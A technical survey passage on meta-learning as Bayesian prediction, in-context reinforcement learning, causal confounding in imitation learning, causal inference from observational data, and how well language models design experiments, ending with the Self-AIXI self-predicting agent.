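*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the method with coins. For each training sequence, we pick a coin at random, with all biases equally likely. We toss it ten times and have the network predict each toss without seeing the bias. If the network gave the actual result probability q, its penalty is −log q, called the log-loss.

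Among the training sequences that begin with two heads, the third toss comes up heads 3/4 of the time, because coins that favour heads produce most of these sequences. The network therefore minimises its penalty by predicting heads with probability 3/4. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, since after h heads in n tosses the probability of another head is (h + 1)/(n + 2). The network can match Bayes' rule without being programmed with it, because each coin produces sequences that begin with two heads in proportion to its posterior probability.

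The argument works for any set of tasks. If we draw a task θ with probability P(θ) and then a sequence x with probability P(x | θ), the expected log-loss of a predictor π is

−Σ P(x) · log π(x), where P(x) = Σ P(θ) · P(x | θ).

This is smallest when π(x) equals P(x), the Bayesian mixture over the tasks. The prior for each task is how often it appears in training.

The network's memory only has to keep what matters for prediction, which for coins is the number of heads and tails. Ortega and colleagues trained a small network on 100,000 sequences and mapped its memory states, which formed nearly the same grid as the possible counts. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) extended the comparison to several prediction and bandit tasks. The trained networks behaved much like the Bayes-optimal solutions and had a similar computational structure,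 in that one could approximately simulate the other.

All this assumes that the network can represent the mixture and learns it during training, and that the new task resembles the training tasks. Learning is also easier when many histories require the same response. For example, 20 coin tosses have about a million possible sequences, but if the response depends only on the number of heads, there are just 21 cases to learn. Without such regularities, the number of responses to learn grows exponentially with the length of the history.

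Meta-learning can also happen without being planned. A network with limited memory that reads one very long stream of data will keep returning to the same memory state, and each stretch between two visits works like a separate training task. The designer can't easily control what such a network learns to learn, according to the 2019 paper.

### Random programs as training tasks

If the prior is the mix of training tasks, we can try to train a network on Solomonoff's prior, M, by generating programs at random and running them. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) did this with a programming language of seven instructions. They ran each program for at most 1,000 steps and kept up to 256 symbols of output. They trained several kinds of network, in three sizes each, for 500,000 rounds with 128 sequences per round.

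They prove that a network trained perfectly on such data would converge to a version of M with limits on running time and program length, and to M itself as the limits are lifted. Programs of the same length don't have to be equally likely. Under mild conditions, any computable way of sampling programs that gives each one some chance produces another universal prior. A better sampling method made interesting programs 137 times more common.

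Nobody can compare a network with M directly, because M is incomputable. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore also trained networks on a simpler family of sources, in which the next bit depends on a varying number of previous bits. An exact Bayesian predictor exists for these sources, and the largest transformer and the largest LSTM (a network with an internal memory state) matched it. On the random programs, every network's loss was below a rough upper bound calculated from the programs' lengths. Transformers trained only on random programs also became slightly more accurate at 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. But the transformers failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those in training.

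These results show that a network can learn Bayesian prediction over a broad class of patterns. Grau-Moya and colleagues don't claim that the network has Solomonoff's guarantee for every computable source, and the results don't show it. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a stronger objection from Sterkenburg, who argued in 2018 that no computable approximation can have any of Solomonoff induction's optimality properties.

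*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) calculates how much a small training error can matter. Suppose one training sequence in a million starts with an unusual string, and after that string a network predicts the next 1,000 bits no better than a coin toss. This raises its average loss by at most 0.001 bits per sequence, so training hardly penalises the error. But in an environment that always produces the unusual string, all 1,000 of the network's next predictions are no better than chance.

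If the network's expected loss is η bits above the minimum, its extra error in an environment with prior weight w can be of order η/w. For Solomonoff's prior, this is η · 2^K, where K is the length of the environment's shortest description, and Li and Teng prove that the bound is tight. Averaged over environments drawn from the prior, the extra error is only of order η. This helps explain why a model can do well on benchmarks but badly on rare tasks.

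Rare histories matter more for an agent than for a forecaster, because an agent's own actions can lead it into them. The random programs in this experiment also took no input, so the networks' outputs never affected what came next. Training an agent in the same way would require programs that respond to actions and some way to score those actions.

### Learning to explore from reward

One way to train such an agent is to score it by its total reward. AIXI's earlier choice between a safe and a risky action can be recast as a two-armed bandit with ten pulls. The left arm always gives a reward of 0.6. The right arm always gives 1 in half of the training tasks and always gives 0 in the other half. The network's input includes its past pulls and rewards, but not which kind of task it is in.

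An agent that always pulls left earns 6. If it pulls right first and switches to left after a payout of 0, it earns 10 in half of the tasks and 5.4 in the rest, for an average of 7.7. Training that maximises average reward therefore favours the second strategy, even though it includes no separate reward for exploration. The strategy with the highest average reward is by definition Bayes-optimal for the training distribution.

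The network also inherits the limits of Bayes-optimal agents. If the right arm pays in only 5% of the training tasks, the network learns never to try that arm, so it will pull the left arm ten times even in a task where the right arm pays.

Training for reward is harder than training for prediction because there are no examples of the best strategy for the network to copy. In the version Ortega and colleagues describe, the network estimates the value of each action, which is the total reward still to come. After every step, training moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the estimate for the next action. The network starts by acting at random, so that it tries every branch, and gradually shifts towards the actions with the highest estimates. In our example, it first learns the value of the last pull. That value then spreads back through the earlier pulls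 until the first pull of the right arm has an estimated value of 7.7. AIXI does the same backward calculation explicitly at every step, whereas the network does it once, during training.

### An expert who answers during training

Another way to score actions is to compare them with an expert's. In 2021, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues found a way to do this without the self-delusion it seems likely to cause, in the work that introduced the example of the prize and the frog.

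In each training game, only the expert is given the prize's location. Suppose the prize is in box 2. The network gives each box a probability of 1/2, draws its action from these probabilities, and opens box 1. The expert's answer is then that it would have opened box 2, so the network's penalty is −log(1/2), or 1 bit. Ortega and colleagues call this counterfactual teaching because the score depends on what the expert would have done, not on the action the network drew.

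The network's own choice still takes effect, so box 1 opens and the frog jumps out. The network's second penalty depends on the probability it had given to a frog. This is factual teaching because it compares a prediction with what actually happened.

The method makes past actions count as interventions because the network chose them itself. It chose box 1 without knowing where the prize was. The prize was there in only half of the training games in which the network opened box 1, so the forecast with the lowest penalty is 1/2, which is P(prize | do(box 1)). If the expert had chosen the boxes, every game with box 1 open would have had a prize in it, and the same network would have learned to expect one with certainty. Nobody has to program the do-operator into the network, but training has to treat the network's chosen action as a fixed input when it adjusts the weights.

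In the two-armed bandit, an expert who knows the task pulls right in half of the tasks and left in the other half. A network taught in this way at first pulls each arm with probability 1/2. Pulling the left arm reveals nothing, so the network keeps the same probabilities until it tries the right arm. From then on, it pulls the same arm as the expert. This is Thompson sampling, and it earns 7.5 on average, slightly less than the 7.7 earned by the network trained for reward. If we instead train a network on recordings of the expert, every game it sees has the expert pulling the same arm ten times, so it will learn to repeat its first pull.

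Counterfactual teaching closely resembles an older algorithm called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), in which an expert also labels the situations that a learner gets into. But DAgger addresses a different problem, which is imperfect copying. A learner that copies a driver imperfectly may drift towards the edge of the road, where the recordings contain no examples because the driver never went there. A more accurate copy drifts less, so DAgger helps it less. Better copying doesn't reduce self-delusion in this way, because even a network that reproduces the expert's recorded behaviour perfectly still opens a random box and predicts that it contains a prize.

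In a conversation with a chatbot, either the user or the chatbot might write any given word, so training would have to cover each word both as an observation and as an intervention. If there were only two possible words, a three-word history would have 64 versions instead of 8.

### Why recordings are not enough

Often the expert is no longer available and we have only recordings. Suppose a recording shows an expert opening box 1 and finding a prize. If we let the network play and it opens box 2, we can't determine from the recording what it should find there.

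Switching to another recording that starts with box 2 would not help, because experts only opened box 2 when the prize was in it. Every such recording shows a prize, so by switching we would move the prize to the box the network chose. The network would find a prize whatever it opened, and training would teach it the delusion that we wanted to prevent. A billion more recordings would not fix this, because they would contain the same two sequences of events in the same proportions.

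Ortega and colleagues left this problem open in 2021. Researchers have since tried several workarounds, each of which adds something to the recordings or replaces them with a different kind of data.

### Inferring what the expert saw

*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) considers a self-driving car that learns from human drivers. The drivers have heard the weather forecast and slow down when there may be ice. The car doesn't have the forecast, and it may infer from its own speed that the road is free of ice.

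Their theoretical solution uses only recordings. It treats each recording i as a hypothesis and estimates two things from it: how the environment responds to actions, and how the expert behaves. The agent then compares its own experience with every recording, using only the environment's responses:

weight of recording i ∝ product of all Pᵢ(next state | state, action).

The agent imitates the experts from the recordings that fit best. The weights leave out the probability of choosing each action, so the agent treats its own past actions as interventions. Vuorio and colleagues prove that this works if there are infinitely many recordings of infinite length, the hidden variable stays fixed within each one, and every recording covers every action in every state infinitely often. An expert who never makes mistakes breaks the last condition, because the recordings never show what the wrong actions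 lead to.

The practical version still assumes that the hidden variable stays fixed, but it doesn't need infinite recordings or complete coverage in each one, because the agent can explore the environment itself. The agent can't see the hidden variable while exploring, so its actions carry no information about it. A network trained on this experience learns to infer the hidden variable from how the environment responds. Vuorio and colleagues then apply this network to the expert recordings and train an imitator to act as the expert would, given the inferred value.

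One test used the five-armed bandit from the work on self-delusion, with 100 pulls per game. Ordinary imitation closely followed the deluded strategy, while the new method converged to the strategy that treats actions as interventions. In three simulated control tasks, the expert had information that the imitator lacked, such as which key fired which engine of a lunar lander. The new method clearly beat ordinary imitation in all three. It matched DAgger, which could keep asking the expert, in two and came close in the third.

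These experiments used an unlimited supply of fresh expert data, and the hidden variable never changed during a game, whereas a real road can be icy in one place and dry in the next. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) presents a method that learns from a fixed set of recordings, without querying the expert. The method distinguishes between hidden variables that the expert could see and those that the expert couldn't see either, which create misleading correlations in the recordings. It uses the history to infer the variables that the expert could see.

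### Copying a learner instead of an expert

Another option is to record a learner that also starts without knowing the answer. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method, called Algorithm Distillation. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learns many separate tasks from scratch. The researchers save its whole learning history on each task, including the early failures, and train a transformer to predict the algorithm's next action from the history so far. Because the recorded behaviour keeps improving, the transformer can predict it well only by inferring what an improved policy would do next.

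The trained transformer then learns new tasks by trial and error with its weights fixed. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning because all the learning takes place in the model's context, the history it receives as input.

In Algorithm Distillation, the original algorithm doesn't know the task. It chooses its actions from the history alone, so the same history leads to the same choice in every task. Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, nevertheless describe the ideal result as posterior sampling, in which the model infers the task and then does what the original algorithm would do in it. Algorithm Distillation can avoid self-delusion if the transformer sees everything that the original algorithm saw, because the recorded actions then contain no hidden knowledge. If the transformer sees only a recent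 part of the history, the actions also reflect earlier experience that it can't see, and self-delusion can return.

Laskin and colleagues tested Algorithm Distillation on a bandit with ten arms and 100 pulls. They trained it to copy UCB, which picks the arm with the highest optimistic estimate of reward. In the training tasks, the reward was usually under an odd-numbered arm. One test used similar tasks, and a second usually put the reward under an even-numbered arm. Algorithm Distillation and RL², an earlier method that trains a network directly for reward, both did well on the first test, but Algorithm Distillation did better on the second. This fits the theory, since training for reward on these tasks teaches a network that even-numbered arms rarely pay off, while UCB doesn't favour either kind of arm. A transformer trained only on expert behaviour did poorly in both tests.

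Algorithm Distillation also worked in mazes with hidden goals, including one where it saw only images, and it needed less experience to learn than the algorithms it copied. But *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) notes that producing the training data may require thousands of separate reinforcement learning runs, and that the ability to learn in context can appear and then fade as training continues.

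### Predicting the best action

*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduces the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, or DPT. DPT still learns from an expert that knows the task, but the expert's actions are not in the history. Each training example contains a history of actions and their results from some task, a current situation, and the best action in that situation. The actions in the history can come from a random policy. The model learns to predict the best action from the history and the current situation.

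In bandits with five arms, DPT matched Thompson sampling and UCB when it collected its own data, although nobody had trained it to explore. It explores because it samples each action from its predicted probabilities of which arm is best, and these are spread across many arms when it has little evidence.

Lee and colleagues also tested DPT in a dark room of 100 squares, where the agent earns a reward only at a hidden goal. The test used goals that had not appeared in training. They gave DPT records of random wandering that had earned 1.1 on average, and DPT earned 61.5. If the records contained a visit to the goal, DPT went straight there.

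An ideally trained DPT is provably equivalent to posterior sampling, the general form of Thompson sampling. For tasks with more than one step, the proof uses a slightly modified version of the training. It assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly and that the data are "compliant", meaning that each action in the history depends only on what came before it, not on hidden knowledge of the task. Any two compliant ways of collecting data that cover the same histories then lead to the same model, so a model trained on random actions can also make correct inferences from its own actions.

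Expert recordings violate this condition. When Lee and colleagues mixed expert actions into the histories, the resulting model behaved differently. An arm that appears often in such data is probably a good one because experts chose it, but it would be wrong for the model to draw the same conclusion about an arm it pulled itself.

DPT needs the best action for every training task, which is easy to supply for an artificial bandit but not for most real problems, so it doesn't solve the problem of recordings. In the dark room, it worked nearly as well when the target actions came from an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trained separately on each task. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) treats DPT as a special case of a broader scheme, in which one algorithm collects the history and another supplies the target actions.

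### In-context reinforcement learning in 2026

Recent work has extended these methods to more tasks and to weaker training data. *Vintix II* (2026) trained a version of DPT on more than 700 million steps from 209 tasks in 10 domains, and held back 46 further tasks for testing. The model did substantially better on unseen tasks than earlier models of its kind, which had mostly adapted well only to tasks they were trained on. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) trains the model to estimate the value of each action from poor-quality data, so training no longer requires labels giving the best action. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) studies how a transformer with fixed weights can estimate the value of a policy from its context. The transformer's estimates improved across tasks with very different correct values, so it is unlikely to have memorised those values.

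Memory still limits these agents, because a transformer's computation grows with the square of its context length. Ma and colleagues built a version of Algorithm Distillation that regularly compresses older history into a short summary. They tested it on a bandit task interrupted halfway by meaningless steps. An ordinary model with a short context lost what it had learned before the interruption and had to explore again. A model with a long context handled 50 meaningless steps, the number used in training, but did much worse with 100 or 200. With 100 and 200 steps, the model with compressed memory performed about as well as UCB, the algorithm it had learned to copy.

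In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether such agents update their beliefs as Bayes' rule requires, using DPT and two variants on three kinds of bandit. In the simpler kinds, a Bayesian agent needs to know only how often it has pulled each arm and the total reward from that arm, so reordering the history should not change the probabilities of its next choice. When Chen and colleagues sorted 5,000 histories by reward, the models' probabilities shifted systematically in every setting.

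The second test checks whether an agent expects its own probabilities to shift on average. If it now gives arm 1 a probability of 0.3, its later probability for arm 1, averaged over all the futures it considers possible, should also be 0.3. Chen and colleagues had the two variants generate thousands of continuations of a history and found systematic drift in this average in all but two of the settings.

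A test on 5,000 samples can detect very small deviations, so a model can fail it and still choose well. One variant earned almost as much as Thompson sampling on bandits with normally distributed rewards. Good performance therefore isn't enough to show that a network has learned Bayesian updating. The results are consistent with the theorem about DPT, which assumes perfect training. Chen and colleagues also rebuilt two of the models so that the order of the history could not affect them. Both still failed when the researchers changed individual rewards but kept each arm's total roughly the same, and the variant that could generate continuations still drifted.

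## What can be learned about interventions by watching alone?

A network that learns from recordings doesn't act during training, so it can learn what actions do only by watching. If nobody intervened in the recorded events, there is a strict limit on what the network can learn, and neither more data nor more computation removes that limit. The limit is much looser if the recordings show other agents intervening.

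### An effect that leaves no trace

Suppose a hospital's records show that half of all patients took a drug, half recovered, and recovery was equally common with and without the drug. The obvious explanation is that the drug does nothing. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, construct another that fits the records just as well. It has four equally common types of patient:

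| Type | Took the drug | Recovered | Recovers if given the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | no |

Giving the drug to everyone would leave the recovery rate at 1/2 if the drug does nothing, but would raise it to 3/4 if the table is right, because patients of type 3 need the drug and never take it. There is no correlation to explain here, whereas the rival theories about the barometer differed over what caused one.

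Following Judea Pearl, Bareinboim and colleagues sort questions into three layers: seeing (what is in the records?), doing (what happens if we intervene?) and imagining (what would have happened if this patient had been treated?). Their causal hierarchy theorem states that the facts at one layer almost never determine the facts at the next. "Almost never" means that a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

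For every causal model, there is another that matches it on all observations but differs on some intervention. If any variable in the original model affects another, one hidden common cause determines all the variables in the second model, so none affects any other. If no variable in the original affects another, the second model adds an effect that observations don't reveal, as in the drug example.

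### Assumptions that settle the question

The theorem compares a model with every conceivable rival, so we can sometimes answer a causal question by ruling out some rivals in advance. Bareinboim and colleagues quote an adage for this, "no causes-in, no causes-out", and stress that their theorem does not make causal inference impossible. If we know the whole causal graph and have measured every variable in it, we can answer the question with the recipe from the barometer example.

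We can often learn an intervention's effect with less information. In another example, 74% of patients who took a drug survived, compared with 32% of those who didn't. But if doctors gave everyone the drug, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if they gave it to no one. The drug helps patients with a natural resistance to the disease and harms the others. Doctors can't see resistance, but they mostly prescribe the drug to patients with high blood pressure, which only resistant patients have in this example.

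If the records include blood pressure, we can adjust for it. We compare treated and untreated patients within each blood-pressure group, then weight the groups by their share of all patients:

P(survival | do(drug)) = Σ P(z) · P(survival | drug, z), summed over the groups z.

About 24% of patients have high blood pressure. Among them, all treated patients and 70% of untreated patients survive. Among the other 76%, 1.6% of treated patients and 31% of untreated patients survive. Averaging these rates, weighted by group size, gives the true survival rates of 25% if everyone is treated and 40% if nobody is. We can also calculate that 47% would survive if only patients with high blood pressure got the drug.

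The adjustment works because resistance influences the prescription only through blood pressure. If doctors also considered how well a patient looked but didn't record it, the adjusted figures could be wrong and no one could tell from the records.

A natural experiment doesn't require a list of confounders. Suppose lorry breakdowns leave the hospital without the drug in some weeks. The breakdowns have nothing to do with how ill the patients are, so they act like an intervention that nobody planned. If 40% of patients survive in those weeks and 44% in ordinary weeks, the doctors' prescribing saves about four patients in a hundred. This measures the effect of the doctors' current prescribing, so we couldn't learn from it that treating everyone would be a disaster. We also have to assume that a breakdown affects survival only through the missing drug, which would be false if the same lorry brought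 other medicines.

### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, argues that nobody can answer questions about interventions from purely observational information, and concludes that learning systems that only fit data are stuck at the bottom layer of his causal hierarchy. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, reply that passive data need not be observational. A scientific paper describes interventions and their results, so someone who only reads it is still learning from interventions. A reader can't learn how a new system works from old papers, but may learn from them how to investigate it.

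The simplest test by Lampinen and colleagues has five variables, A to E, linked by a random causal graph that changes in every episode. The agent can set any variable to 4 or −4 and has five steps to experiment. A cue then names one variable, and the agent earns more reward the higher it makes that variable. An expert intervenes on each variable in turn, infers the graph, and then picks the action that best raises the named variable. The researchers trained a transformer to predict the expert's actions and never let it act during training.

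One kind of causal link was held out of training. In the 1,277 graph structures available for training, D never influenced E, even indirectly, although a common cause could make the two correlate. In the test graphs, the goal was to raise E, and the strongest influence on E ran through D. In one version of the test, the best action was to set D itself. In the other, an ancestor of D could be the better choice.

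The transformer earned close to the optimal reward in both versions. To check whether it was using shortcuts, Lampinen and colleagues compared its goal-seeking actions with those of four simple rules. One rule repeated whichever experiment had produced the highest value of the goal variable. Another chose the experiment that had changed the goal variable most, and reversed the sign of the intervention if the change was downward. The last two used only correlations, one controlling for the other variables and one not. The transformer's actions agreed with the expert's significantly more often than with those of any simple rule. When all effects were linear, the simple rules came closer to the expert, and the difference was smaller.

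The agent needed to experiment at test time to do well. A variant that only watched samples from the graph, in both training and testing, did better than an agent with no information about the graph but much worse than one that could intervene, as the hierarchy theorem would lead us to expect. Variety in training also mattered, since the transformer generalised less well when trained on 428 graph structures and poorly when trained on 195.

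The transformer could also adapt its experiments to a cue. In a version with ten variables, the cue showed which five were relevant, and the expert experimented only on those. The transformer learned to do the same for sets of five that it had never seen together.

### Explanations as evidence

Explanations made a large difference in a harder environment, where the agent saw images of objects that varied in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, the agent earned a reward for picking up the object that was unique in one of these features, but it wasn't told which feature. It could first transform objects to test, for example, whether a unique shape earned the reward. During training, the agent also had to predict a sentence that explained each result. Without this extra task, agents learned and generalised less readily.

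Explanations could even supply the kind of causal assumption that the records lacked. In one set of training episodes, the rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so the rewards did not reveal which feature mattered. When Lampinen and colleagues later separated the features, agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape chose the object with the unique shape, and those that had learned to predict explanations about texture chose by texture.

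The last test used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict the next word. Its prompt contained four example games in which only two of the three features ever mattered, followed by a new game in which the third did. Chinchilla could apply the strategy to the third feature if the examples included explanations and reasoning, but not without them. Lampinen and colleagues had chosen the prompt, out of ten candidates, that worked best on the two familiar features, so the test shows what the model can do with a good prompt, not what it does by default.

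The demonstrators were experts who intervened, so these results do not show that a learner can discover experimentation from pure observation. In the five-variable task, the expert also followed a nearly fixed routine, and any agent that copied the routine was sure to collect the information it needed. The record included the expert's experiments, so the learner could see the evidence behind the expert's later choices. This avoids the problem that arises when recorded experts have knowledge that the learner cannot see. The graphs were also small and had no feedback loops.

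### What capable agents must have learned

The reverse question is what an agent must know to cope well with interventions. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes one decision, with a known payoff, in a world that someone may have altered. The agent is told what was altered but can't practise in the altered world. They prove that if the agent decides optimally after every alteration in a broad class, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities for everything that influences the payoff.

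The fisherman with the barometer, who earns 10 in calm weather and loses 20 in a storm, can illustrate the method. He should stay ashore if the probability of a storm is above 1/3. We tell him that someone has forced the needle down and that, with probability q, someone has also made a storm certain. We then find the value of q at which he stops sailing. Let s be the probability of a storm after someone forces the needle down. At the switching point,

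q + (1 − q) · s = 1/3.

If he switches at q = 1/6, then s = 0.2, the ordinary rate of storms, so his decisions show that forcing the needle doesn't affect the weather. If he thought the barometer controlled the weather, he would put s at 0.69 and stay ashore even at q = 0.

If the agent is slightly suboptimal, the reconstructed model is slightly wrong and may lack some weak causal links. The theorem also limits what training can do. Data on readings and storms alone don't determine the direction of the causal arrow, so without further assumptions, no algorithm can train an agent on them to cope with every alteration.

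The proof requires that the best decision depends on the state of the world and that the decision doesn't influence the world. The second condition excludes most of reinforcement learning, but Richens and Everitt expect that they can drop it. A more serious objection is that the agent must cope with changes to every variable in its environment, and with random mixtures of those changes, which no real agent does. An agent that copes with fewer changes may need less causal knowledge, but the theorem doesn't specify how much less.

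Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the world fixed and vary the goals. The world has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its behaviour then reveals the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

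√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 1/2 and an agent that succeeds half as often as an optimal agent, this bound is 0.1 when n = 101 and 0.01 when n = 10,001.

A lever that sometimes lights a lamp illustrates how the proof works. The agent reaches its goal if it presses a red button and the lamp then lights at most k times in 100 pulls, or if it presses a blue button and the lamp lights more than k times. A good agent presses the button for the likelier outcome, so if it switches from blue to red as k passes 30, the lamp lights on about 30% of pulls.

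Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that pursues only immediate goals, by contrast, can be optimal without revealing anything about the size of these probabilities, so it needs no such model.

The model recovered from many goals is also less than a full causal model. Suppose sleep and stress change together within each time step, and the agent can't set either one alone. Whether sleep affects stress or stress affects sleep, the predictions for every action are then the same, so the agent can reach its goals without knowing which is right. It would need to know only if someone altered one of the two directly. Reaching many goals in a fixed world therefore takes strictly less causal knowledge than coping with altered worlds.

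*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that act at random or can't see everything. One objection to the theorem had been that real agents are often like this. For agents that randomise, the proof requires δ to be below 1/2.

Requiring competence at every goal is also unrealistic. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee for them. The recovered model's average error still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the length of goal that the agents handled well on average. But the goals in the proof test for the probabilities almost directly, and most practical tasks don't. Both theorems show that we could extract a model from an agent's behaviour, but not that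 the agent plans with it.

### How well do language models choose experiments?

Language models have read a vast number of reports of experiments, so they could have learned how to run them. However, benchmarks from 2026 suggest that many models are much better at interpreting evidence than at deciding which evidence to collect.

In *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a hidden fault has reduced the output of a system such as a greenhouse or a data centre. The agent has 15 experiments to find out which of about 25 controls will repair it. A repair counts if it achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement and the agent describes the causes correctly. In a separate test, the agent answers specific questions, such as whether one variable affects another, so it doesn't have to work out what to ask.

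| Model | Repairs accepted | Specific questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 43% | 62% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 17% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | below 4% | 96% |

The low question scores of the two GPT models may be due to the program that ran them. On a related set of tasks, they scored 41% and 47% with that program and 77% with a simpler one. The results for Claude and Gemini are clearer, since both could answer a causal question when given one but rarely found the right questions themselves. Chen and colleagues traced where the investigations stopped. Most open-weight models tested an effective control on its own in fewer than half of the cases. The strongest models tested the right controls but often missed the dose or combination that worked. Agents that tried a working repair almost always recommended it. None of the three leading models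 repaired systems with two independent faults more than 6% of the time.

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on finding the direct causes of an outcome. To separate direct from indirect causes by experiment, an agent has to change one variable while holding the others fixed. One mid-range model identified the causes in 14 of 15 cases when given data from properly controlled experiments, compared with 9 of 15 when given the same amount of data from poorly controlled ones. Among the classified errors from agents' own experiments on linear systems, Liu and colleagues attributed 94.4% to experimental design. This breakdown may understate how much trouble the models have interpreting results, because an agent that never makes a proper comparison cannot show whether it would interpret one correctly.

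A budget 125 times larger raised the success rate on linear systems from 17% to 78%, mostly because the agents tested more variables. Even with the largest budget, they ran a controlled experiment in only 15% of episodes.

Games with unknown rules show a similar pattern. In *DiG-bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 won 50 of 70 games without being told the rules, the most of any model. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18, but it won 69 when given a short description of the rules with no strategy advice. According to *Schema* (2026), at least one person solved each game on a first attempt.

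Simple methods can compete with language models at choosing experiments. *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) measured the expected information gain of experiments in a game about hidden rules for arranging objects. Random arrangements were a surprisingly strong baseline for agents built on GPT-5.6 Terra. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) scored how well agents recovered causal arrows. A classical algorithm scored 42.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 31.7%, random guessing 23.6% and GPT-5.4 22.9%. Deb and colleagues present these as calibration results for a test still in development, since random guessing should not score so high.

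### Knowing without doing

In most of these failures, the agent never obtained the fact it needed, but a model can also have the fact and fail to act on it. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), a language model played a multi-armed bandit. Before choosing, it calculated an optimistic estimate for each arm, as the UCB algorithm does. Its calculations identified the right arm 89% of the time, but it often chose the best of the arms it had already tried instead. Teaching this model more about exploration would not help much, because it could usually calculate the right arm already.

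*The belief-action gap in language model agents* measures this kind of failure in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, as it moves through a grid with a key and a locked door. The researchers decoded the model's beliefs about its situation from its internal activity and inferred from its choices how much it valued each situation. The gap is the value the model loses by not taking the action that these beliefs and values favour. Over 3,194 decisions, the gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Reasoning brought the model's actions more into line with the decoded beliefs, even though those beliefs became less precise. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and still walked into it. A weakness of such measurements is that information researchers can decode from a model may not be in a form the model can use.

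Some failures fall between the two kinds. Every variable in *Causal Discovery Bench* is visible, so an agent can often find the direct causes by adjusting ordinary observations, without an experiment. Liu and colleagues found that in 80% of linear episodes with stored observations, the agent had enough data to identify the causes but never did the calculation. They also gave a five-step procedure to three models that had never run a controlled experiment unprompted. All three then ran controlled experiments, but their final answers were still worse than those of stronger models.

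## Can an agent predict its own behaviour instead of planning?

AIXI plans by working backwards from every future it considers possible, and it repeats the whole calculation after each percept. People rarely do this. Someone who takes a job in another city relies on a rough idea of how they will behave once there, rather than working out every later decision first. An agent could do the same if it learned to predict its own actions. Since 2023, researchers have been working out when such an agent matches a planner. The main difficulty is that the agent may never see how it would behave in situations it avoids.

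### From search to habit

MuZero, a Google DeepMind system that learned chess, Go and Atari games without being given the rules, plans each move by searching through possible continuations, guided by the moves its neural network suggests. It then trains the network to predict the move the search selected, so the next search starts from better suggestions. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues note in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023) that this works well in practice, but that there was little theory of why it should lead to optimal behaviour. AIXI doesn't help to explain it, because it learns about its environment but stores nothing from its planning.

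Catt and colleagues therefore define an agent, Self-AIXI, that does almost no planning. It has two Bayesian mixtures. One is ξ, AIXI's mixture over environments. The other, ζ, is a mixture over the policies that the agent itself might be following:

ζ(a | history) = Σ ω(π | history) · π(a | history), summed over all policies π.

After each action, Bayes' rule raises the weight ω of every policy that gave the action a higher probability than ζ did. Percepts update the weights of the environments in the same way. The two sets of weights are separate, so an action is evidence only about the agent's policy, not about hidden facts in the world. Self-AIXI can therefore learn from its own actions without the self-delusion of the imitator that chose between the prize and the frog.

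Self-AIXI chooses the action a with the highest Q(h, a), the discounted reward it expects if it takes a after history h and from then on behaves as ζ predicts. AIXI does a similar calculation but assumes the best possible action at every later step, so it has to find those actions first, whereas Self-AIXI optimises only the current one.

Suppose a machine has a green button that gives a reward of 1 and a red button that gives no reward, and the agent knows this. The agent assigns weight 3/4 to the hypothesis that it presses buttons at random and 1/4 to the hypothesis that it always presses green. It therefore expects to press green with probability 3/4 · 1/2 + 1/4 = 0.625.

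- In round 1, green has the higher value, so the agent presses it. The weight of "always green" rises to 0.25/0.625 = 0.4, and the predicted probability of green rises to 0.7.
- In round 2, the agent presses green again. The weight of "always green" rises to 0.4/0.7 = 0.57, and the predicted probability of green to 0.79.

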